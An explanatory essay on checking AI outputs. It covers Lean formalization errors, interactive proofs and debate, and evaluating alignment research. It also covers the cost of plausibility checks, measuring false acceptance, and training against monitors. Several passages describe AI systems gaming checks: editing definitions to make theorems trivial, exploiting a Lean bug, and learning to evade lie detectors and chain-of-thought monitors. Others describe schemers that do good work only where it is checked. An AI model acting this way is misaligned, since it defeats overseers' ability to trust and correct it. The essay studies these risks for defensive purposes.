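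In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often translations into Lean compile but misstate the original problem. Eight systems translated 227 university-level statements, without proving them. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10. The most successful system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could send drafts to Lean and read the error messages. 87.2 per cent of its translations compiled, but only 57.7 per cent counted as faithful. Human reviewers examined the 67 that compiled but that the judges rejected, and a majority agreed that 54 were wrong. So at least 27 per cent of the agent's compiling translations misstated the problem.

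Lean's error messages accounted for most of the agent's gain in translations that compiled, but the judges rejected nearly half of the extra ones. Like validation errors for JSON records, these messages can help a model satisfy the checker without getting the meaning right.

Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. As a judge, GPT-5.2 accepted 83 per cent of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21 per cent of those it had produced itself without tools. Across 454 attempts, it rejected 54 of the newer models' translations that compiled, but a closer review found real errors in only four of the 54. The review relied on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. It also left out the translations that the judge had accepted, and in human audits of older systems, about 4 per cent of accepted translations were wrong.

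Experts make mistakes with harder theorems too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing Lean versions of the main theorems from 50 of the journal's papers. They reviewed every statement by hand, and AI models then found mistakes in 11 of them. In seven other cases, the published theorem was false as written because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. In one, an upper limit on a positive number contained the logarithm of a quantity that could equal 1. When it did, the logarithm was 0, and the theorem required a positive number to be no greater than zero.

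After Browning and colleagues posted the challenge in August 2026, other teams submitted accepted formal proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems in less than seven weeks. If models can prove formal statements this quickly, more of the risk is that someone writes the wrong statement.

A translator can also hide an error by fixing it. Suppose a model writes that if a is greater than b and b is greater than c, then c is greater than a. If a second model translates this into Lean but writes the conclusion as "a is greater than c", Lean will confirm the translated step even though the original was wrong. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this silent correction. It is a particular danger for people who use Lean to check a model's ordinary written reasoning.

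The statement must also stay the same while a model looks for a proof. *h1* (2026) warns that a model that can edit the definitions a theorem uses can make the theorem trivially true, much as an agent can pass a test by rewriting it. To prevent this, Rute (2025) recommends "challenge files", which fix the statement in advance, but adds that the file may misstate the problem. The software around the kernel can also fail. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe at least three supposed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on a bug in older versions of Lean. The bug made a command report success although the kernel had never checked the theorem.

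### Interactive proofs

The checker for networks uses an interactive proof when it questions a program about shuffled copies. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks questions before deciding whether to accept it. An honest prover should almost always convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover, however clever or dishonest, should have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one. Interactive proofs are attractive for language models because the verifier doesn't need to see how the prover works.

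The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace this verifier with a person who has limited time and sometimes gets a check wrong. They prove an upper limit on the chance that the person accepts a false claim, whatever strategy the model uses. Applying this limit requires knowing how often a single check can pass a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake.

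More checks stop more false claims, but they also give true claims more chances to fail. Suppose each check passes a false claim half the time, and the person checking wrongly fails a true claim 2 per cent of the time. With 20 checks, a false claim has less than one chance in a million of passing them all, but a true claim has only a 67 per cent chance. With five checks, those chances are about 3 per cent and 90 per cent.

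Random checks also help much less if an error appears in only one place. In one of Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's examples, a conference organiser wants to know whether a model's schedule contains a conflict. If the schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks only one, checking a requirement at random finds the problem one time in 100. The organiser would have to check 95 different requirements to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 per cent. Freivalds' test needs far fewer checks because a single wrong entry makes at least half of the possible checks fail.

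Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also tried the approach by having one language model question another on difficult exam problems. The questioning model rejected most of the other model's deliberately wrong answers. But the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest only for some tasks and pairs of models. These simulations had no human verifiers, and the chance that a language model's questions will expose a false claim is unknown, so the mathematical guarantee didn't apply.

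### Debate

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Suppose one model states the total of an invoice with 1,024 lines, a second model disputes it, and the judge has time to read only one line. The judge asks the first model for the subtotal of each half. If the subtotals don't add up to the total, the claim fails. If they do add up but the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and the second model points to it. The first model then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds only one line is left, and the judge checks it against the invoice.

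A false total always loses this debate if the second model can identify a wrong half every time. The judge only has to do ten additions and read one line. But in many real arguments, an opponent may suspect that a conclusion is wrong without being able to identify the faulty step. The judge also has to read the last line correctly. According to Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as correct by definition, so their guarantees don't protect against a mistake that people would make at that last step.

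Splitting an argument into steps doesn't always make it easier for people to judge. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite an experiment in which each person saw only one step of an argument. Participants spotted some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges in earlier studies were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single model argue for an answer that was right or wrong at random. Accuracy also rose when the debaters were more capable. The first result shows that an opponent helps against a misleading advocate, but because the single model argued for the wrong answer half the time, it doesn't show that debate is better than asking one model that is trying to be accurate. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the benefit may fade on harder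 questions, if debaters rely more on hunches they can't fully explain.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, for example by rejecting a faulty proof because of a step that was fine. A researcher who recorded only final verdicts would count this as a success. Recchia and colleagues therefore collected long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, most with expert notes on where the errors are. In one part of the programming set, each argument correctly classifies a program as right or wrong but misidentifies what is wrong with it.

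### Research without an early test

Debates and interactive proofs work best when the questions lead to something a verifier can settle, such as a line on an invoice. In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith argues that some of this research, which the essay calls conceptual research, has no such check. Experiments and formal proofs aren't available when people need to evaluate the work, so they can only think about it and argue. In experimental research, people who disagree about what a result means can run another experiment. Examples of conceptual research include accounts of how an AI system might cause harm, overall strategies, and safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

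Suppose an AI system writes a safety case for a much more capable successor. Reviewers can check its citations, repeat its experiments and look for contradictions. But the central claim may be that results from today's models will also hold for the successor, and nobody can observe that before developers have to decide whether to build it.

People have a poor record of judging such work. Carlsmith points to philosophy, politics and predictions about the future, where disagreements last far longer than in the experimental sciences. Alignment researchers also disagree about which of their field's existing work is good, so there may be no expert consensus to test a new way of judging it against. Help from AI might not be enough. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers would get far in evaluating new string theory research, even if they split the evaluation into small tasks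 and listened to AI systems debate the research.

Anyone who thinks people could solve alignment by themselves must also think people can recognise good alignment research, since they would have to evaluate their own. Carlsmith mentions this argument but sees a gap in it, because researchers usually have good reason to believe their colleagues are trying to do good work, and they may not have the same evidence about an AI system.

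Carlsmith gives several other reasons for hope. The first automated researchers need only match the best human experts, and people should find their work easier to evaluate than superhuman work. Companies in many industries need better ways to evaluate AI output, so they will probably invest in finding them. Some conceptual questions become testable over time, as happened with older ideas about how AI systems might deceive their developers. Researchers can also test which evaluation methods work, at least on questions with known answers.

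Experiments can also provide evidence about the system that produces the research. This evidence matters most when reviewers can learn little from the research itself. Suppose reviewers approve 90 per cent of sound proposals and 60 per cent of unsound ones. If half of a system's proposals are sound, approval raises the chance that a proposal is sound from 50 to 60 per cent. If other evidence shows that 90 per cent of the system's proposals are sound, approval raises the chance to 93 per cent. In the second case, nearly all of the confidence comes from what people know about the system.

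That evidence has to come mostly from tasks whose results people can check, so they also need a reason to think the system works just as well on tasks they can't check. Carlsmith worries especially about scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims to gain power. Such a system could do excellent work where people can check it while sabotaging the rest. If an honest system would have built up the same record, people can't use that record to tell which kind of system they have.

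## When is a plausibility check enough?

Most outputs are easier to judge than a safety case. Someone could check them against the truth, but a plausibility check takes less time or money and may be enough.

Shrivastava and Aditya (2026) point out in *COVE* that checks written as ordinary code cost so little that they can run on every output. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that rule-based citation checks cost a fraction of a cent per reference, about a hundredth of the price of asking a language model. Running the model as an agent cost two to five times as much as asking it directly, without a matching gain in accuracy.

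Quick plausibility checks also remove whole classes of error before anyone looks more closely. If software rejects every record with a word in place of the total, the person who compares totals with invoices doesn't have to review those records.

### When a further check pays

Suppose a company has 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong. A free plausibility check stops 300 of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, leaving 9,700 outputs, of which 700 are wrong. The company could also check each remaining output against its source for $1, which would stop 95 per cent of those errors, or 665. It would spend $9,700, or about $14.60 for each error stopped. If an error that gets through costs the company less than $14.60 on average, the plausibility check is enough.

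The break-even cost depends on the error rate and the quality of the further check. In the first four rows below, the free check stops 30 per cent of the errors.

| Situation | Errors the further check stops | Cost of the further check | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 665 | $9,700 | $14.60 |
| Only 100 outputs are wrong | About 67 | $9,970 | $150 |
| 5,000 outputs are wrong | 3,325 | $8,500 | $2.60 |
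| The further check stops only 20% of errors | 140 | $9,700 | $69 |
| There is no free check | 950 | $10,000 | $10.50 |

The last row shows that if an error costs $12, the further check is worth buying on its own but not after the free check, which has already removed 285 of the errors the further check would have caught. False rejections also affect the break-even cost, which would rise to about $16 if the further check rejected 2 per cent of the 9,000 right outputs and each rejection cost $5 to sort out.

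Optimisation pressure can produce the result in the fourth row, because a check stops fewer errors once a model learns to satisfy it. The company may then need a different further check, since a break-even cost of $69 doesn't mean that the plausibility check has become good enough. The model could also learn to satisfy the free check, and a company relying on that check alone would then accept all 1,000 errors instead of 700.

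Factories have long faced the same choice. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule from the quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of faulty parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the product later. Otherwise it should inspect only a sample, to make sure the fault rate hasn't changed.

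In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 testing each circuit, and a faulty circuit cost $30 to repair once it was inside a set. Testing every circuit would have paid if more than one in 100 was faulty. Only about one in 6,700 was faulty, but the company tested them all and wasted nearly 30 cents on each. At a department store, by contrast, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so it paid to check every transaction even though only one in 1,000 was wrong.

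Deming's rule assumes that a final test finds every faulty part before the product leaves the factory. A wrong invoice total may never be noticed, so a company that counts only the errors it hears about will underestimate their cost.

Rare disasters can also dominate the average cost of an error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a scale of harm for a coding agent's actions, from 0 for something reversible, like overwriting a scratch file, to 10 for something irreversible, like leaking a company's entire source code. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost $1 and the other costs $20,000. The average is about $21, which is more than $14.60, so the further check pays for itself even though nearly every error costs only $1. If the company can tell which actions are irreversible, it can save money by checking only those.

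### Checking only the suspicious outputs

Inspecting every item or none makes sense when all items are equally likely to be faulty. If a company can tell which outputs are more likely to be wrong, it can concentrate its checks on those.

*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a deployed system that sends a page to full review if the model's confidence in any field is below 0.99. In a test of this rule, 19 of the 2,702 pages that passed were wrong, and 97.2 per cent of the wrong pages went to full review. But no rule the researchers tried reached 99 per cent accuracy in every village, so a threshold that works on one set of documents may fail on another.

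A model's own confidence signals can also be nearly useless. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) tested what share of the fields in financial documents a system could approve automatically if at most 10 per cent of those approved could be wrong. Using the model's own signals, such as whether it repeated its answer when asked again, the system could approve only 0.1 to 7.0 per cent of the fields. It could approve 49 to 72 per cent by combining other evidence and comparing different models' answers.

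How suspicious an output must be to justify human review depends on the cost of the review relative to the cost of a missed error. In its experiments on content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) assumes that a human review costs about 64 per cent as much as an undetected error. At that ratio, even a perfect reviewer is worth using only when the model is more than about 64 per cent likely to be wrong.

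Sending only suspicious outputs to review saves money, but even a perfect review can't catch errors that the screening check accepts. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives the average cost per output as the cost of screening plus the share of outputs sent to review times the cost of a review. In the example above, the free check would send 300 outputs to a $1 review, for a total of $300 instead of $9,700, but the 700 errors it accepts would never be reviewed.

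Anthropic screens the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, in this way. A language model first gives a one-word verdict on whether to block an action, and reasons at length only if the verdict is to block. The screening model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's own messages, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

A plausibility check can miss a larger share of a stronger model's errors. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had one model check maths answers from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. It accepted 12 per cent of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55 per cent of those from a model 28 times as large. On harder problems, a stronger checker accepted only about 5 per cent of wrong answers. However, it sent 46 per cent of all answers on to a more expensive model when only 39 per cent were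 wrong, which used up much of the saving. These models are now old, and each result comes from a single run. But the larger model's errors were presumably subtler, and that could happen with any generation of models.

### Measuring how often a check accepts errors

A check's own records can't show which errors it accepted. Rajput and colleagues trained a small model on corrections of the answers their checker had rejected. The error rate implied by the checker's verdicts was about 3 per cent throughout, while the rate measured against the answer key was between 14 and 32 per cent.

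To find the false acceptance rate, someone has to check the correctness of a random sample that includes accepted outputs. Suppose the company grades 500 of the 9,700 outputs that passed the free check and finds 36 errors. That error rate of 7.2 per cent implies about 698 errors among all the accepted outputs. The check also rejected 300 errors, so its false acceptance rate is about 698 out of 998, or 70 per cent. If the company had examined only the 300 rejected outputs, it would have found every rejection justified and might have thought the check was excellent.

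Grouping outputs by the model's confidence before sampling can make the estimate of accuracy more precise, even if the confidence is badly calibrated. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated this with GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions. With 200 graded answers, the estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when each group's share of the sample matched its share of all the answers. A simple random sample would have been off by about 2.8 points, and taking equal numbers from every group increased the error to 4.6 points.

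An AI judge can grade far more outputs than people can, but people still have to measure its mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having both people and the judge grade a smaller set of outputs, then using the judge's error rates on that set to correct its overall score. This often doesn't reduce the human work. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of models on text questions, and the method needed fewer human labels than grading a random sample directly for only six of them. On questions with images, it needed fewer for none.

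Claude Sonnet 5, for example, correctly judged about 84 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers. But about 81 per cent of all GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have done almost as well. Using Sonnet would have required four times as many human labels as grading directly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the human-graded set is small, and can be misleading when that set differs from the outputs in use.

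Planting errors is a quicker way to collect wrong outputs. The company could take 100 correctly read invoices, swap two digits in each total, and count how many its check accepts. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports a similar study, in which 1,053 paid testers decided whether to approve a coding agent's actions. They caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands Anthropic had planted, while an automatic screen caught 89 per cent. The false acceptance rates for planted commands were therefore about 86 and 11 per cent, but the agent's natural mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

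Suppose the company's check accepts none of 100 wrong outputs. Its false acceptance rate could still be about 3 per cent, because a check with that rate has a 5 per cent chance of catching all 100 errors (0.97^100). This estimate comes from the "rule of three". If something hasn't happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for its rate is 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications.

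Here n is the number of wrong outputs, not all outputs. If one output in ten is wrong, the company has to grade about 1,000 at random to find 100 errors. Showing that fewer than 0.1 per cent of wrong outputs are accepted would take 3,000 errors with no acceptances, or about 30,000 graded outputs.

### Keeping a check out of training

A check's measured false acceptance rate may no longer hold once developers train a model to pass it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts an argument that using a test after training is very different from using it during training. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.

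Suppose nine in ten of a developer's training ideas produce a misaligned model. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model would make it pass. If the developer trains 1,000 models and then applies the test, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models pass, so a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned.

If the developer instead penalises models during training for failing the test, the misaligned ones may make the small change that lets them pass. Almost every model then passes, and only about 10 per cent of those are aligned. Discarding finished models also selects among them, but it doesn't teach any of them to pass.

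One objection is that real attempts aren't independent draws. A developer's ideas may share the same flaw, in which case trying more of them won't help. Developers also use the test results to choose their next idea, so the test gradually influences training even when it is held back. Trying again is expensive, since only 18 per cent of the models in the example pass and the developer would need five or six full training runs on average. Holding the test back achieves little if the test is weaker and the ideas are worse. If 1 per cent of models are aligned and these are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2 per cent.

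Critics also point out that training on a test might make more models aligned. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent, the developer would be better off than with the held-back test, even if every model then passed. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites some evidence that this can happen, from experiments by the research organisation FAR in which a lie detector helped to set the training reward. When the detector caught less than about 70 per cent of lies, models learned to evade it and lied more than 85 per cent of the time. They lied less than 25 per cent of the time when the detector caught more than about 80 per cent of lies, or when there were tighter limits on how far training could change the model.

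*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* works out how large the benefit has to be. Suppose 70 of 100 possible models are aligned, 20 scheme in ways that a monitor detects, and 10 scheme undetected. If training removes the 20 detected schemers and changes nothing else, the share of undetected schemers rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent. To keep it at 10 per cent, training has to improve the odds of an aligned model over an undetected schemer from 7:1 to 9:1. If the monitor had detected 40 schemers and only 50 models were aligned, the odds would have to improve from 5:1 to 9:1. So the more often a monitor detects scheming, the more the odds have to improve before training is safer than doing nothing.

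Nobody knows how to measure this improvement well, which is a good reason to keep at least some checks out of training. In the earlier experiment, Zhou could see that a judge's rising acceptance rate was false progress only because the answer key was not used in the reward. Training on frequent, minor failures may still be reasonable. For example, the invoice company could use its arithmetic rules in training and hold back the comparison with the invoices. A held-back check is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the check used in training.

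Developers have found it hard to keep checks separate from training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed models' written reasoning to a training signal. One error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI had a similar accident and published an investigation of its effects. Redwood Research warns in its review of that investigation that a model that rarely mentions misaligned goals could learn to stop mentioning them without changing its overall monitorability score.

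*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may also learn to make its reasoning look safe, even when the reward is based only on the outputs. Harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to harmless-looking outputs, so training can reinforce both.

### An order of checks for invoices

The invoice company could run its checks in the order below, with the cheapest first.

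| Check | If the output fails | If the check can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests format, types and ranges | The model reads the invoice once more, then a person does | A person fills in any missing field |
| Software tests whether the lines, net amount, VAT and total agree | A person rereads all the figures, since any of them could be wrong | The invoice goes on with a note that the sums are untested |
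| Software looks for each value next to its label on the invoice | A person reads that field | A better text reader tries the page, then a person |
| A second model reads the invoice without seeing the first answer | A person settles the difference | A person reads the invoice |
| Software compares the invoice with the order and the receipt of goods | The company holds the payment and asks the supplier | The manager who ordered the goods decides |
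| A person reads every invoice above 10,000 euros and a random sample of the rest | The company corrects the record and looks for similar errors | A second person reads the invoice |

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe similar checks for insurance claims, including the search for each value near its label. They work for FlowX.AI, which has a commercial interest in the system, and their performance figures are illustrative. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) provides independent evidence for the search. In its test of Claude Sonnet 5 on a difficult set of documents, the values that software could locate in the text were right 35 percentage points more often than the others.

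The last column matters because software otherwise tends to treat an undecided case as a pass. *Grading the Graders* (2026) asks designers to decide in advance whether to mark such a case as unsure or send it to someone else, and warns that "Silence is a decision." In *SAGE* (2026), a system that extracts rules from company guidelines, 99.1 per cent of 3,896 rules passed the structural check. The next stage approved 71.4 per cent and sent the rest to people. A later consistency check removed 117 duplicates, 84 of which the system had already approved.

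People also need a specific question to answer. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) describes showing a customer's experts an AI agent's 2,500-word description of one of their programs. They read the first 10 to 20 lines and said it looked good. Microsoft recommends asking experts to confirm or correct each business rule separately. A reviewer checking an invoice could type in the total before seeing the model's answer, so that a plausible but wrong figure can't influence their reading.

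The random sample shows whether the earlier checks still work. If it contains more errors than the company can tolerate, people should read every invoice until someone finds the cause. The company should also take a larger sample whenever it changes the model or starts receiving a new kind of invoice, because the old false acceptance rates may no longer apply.
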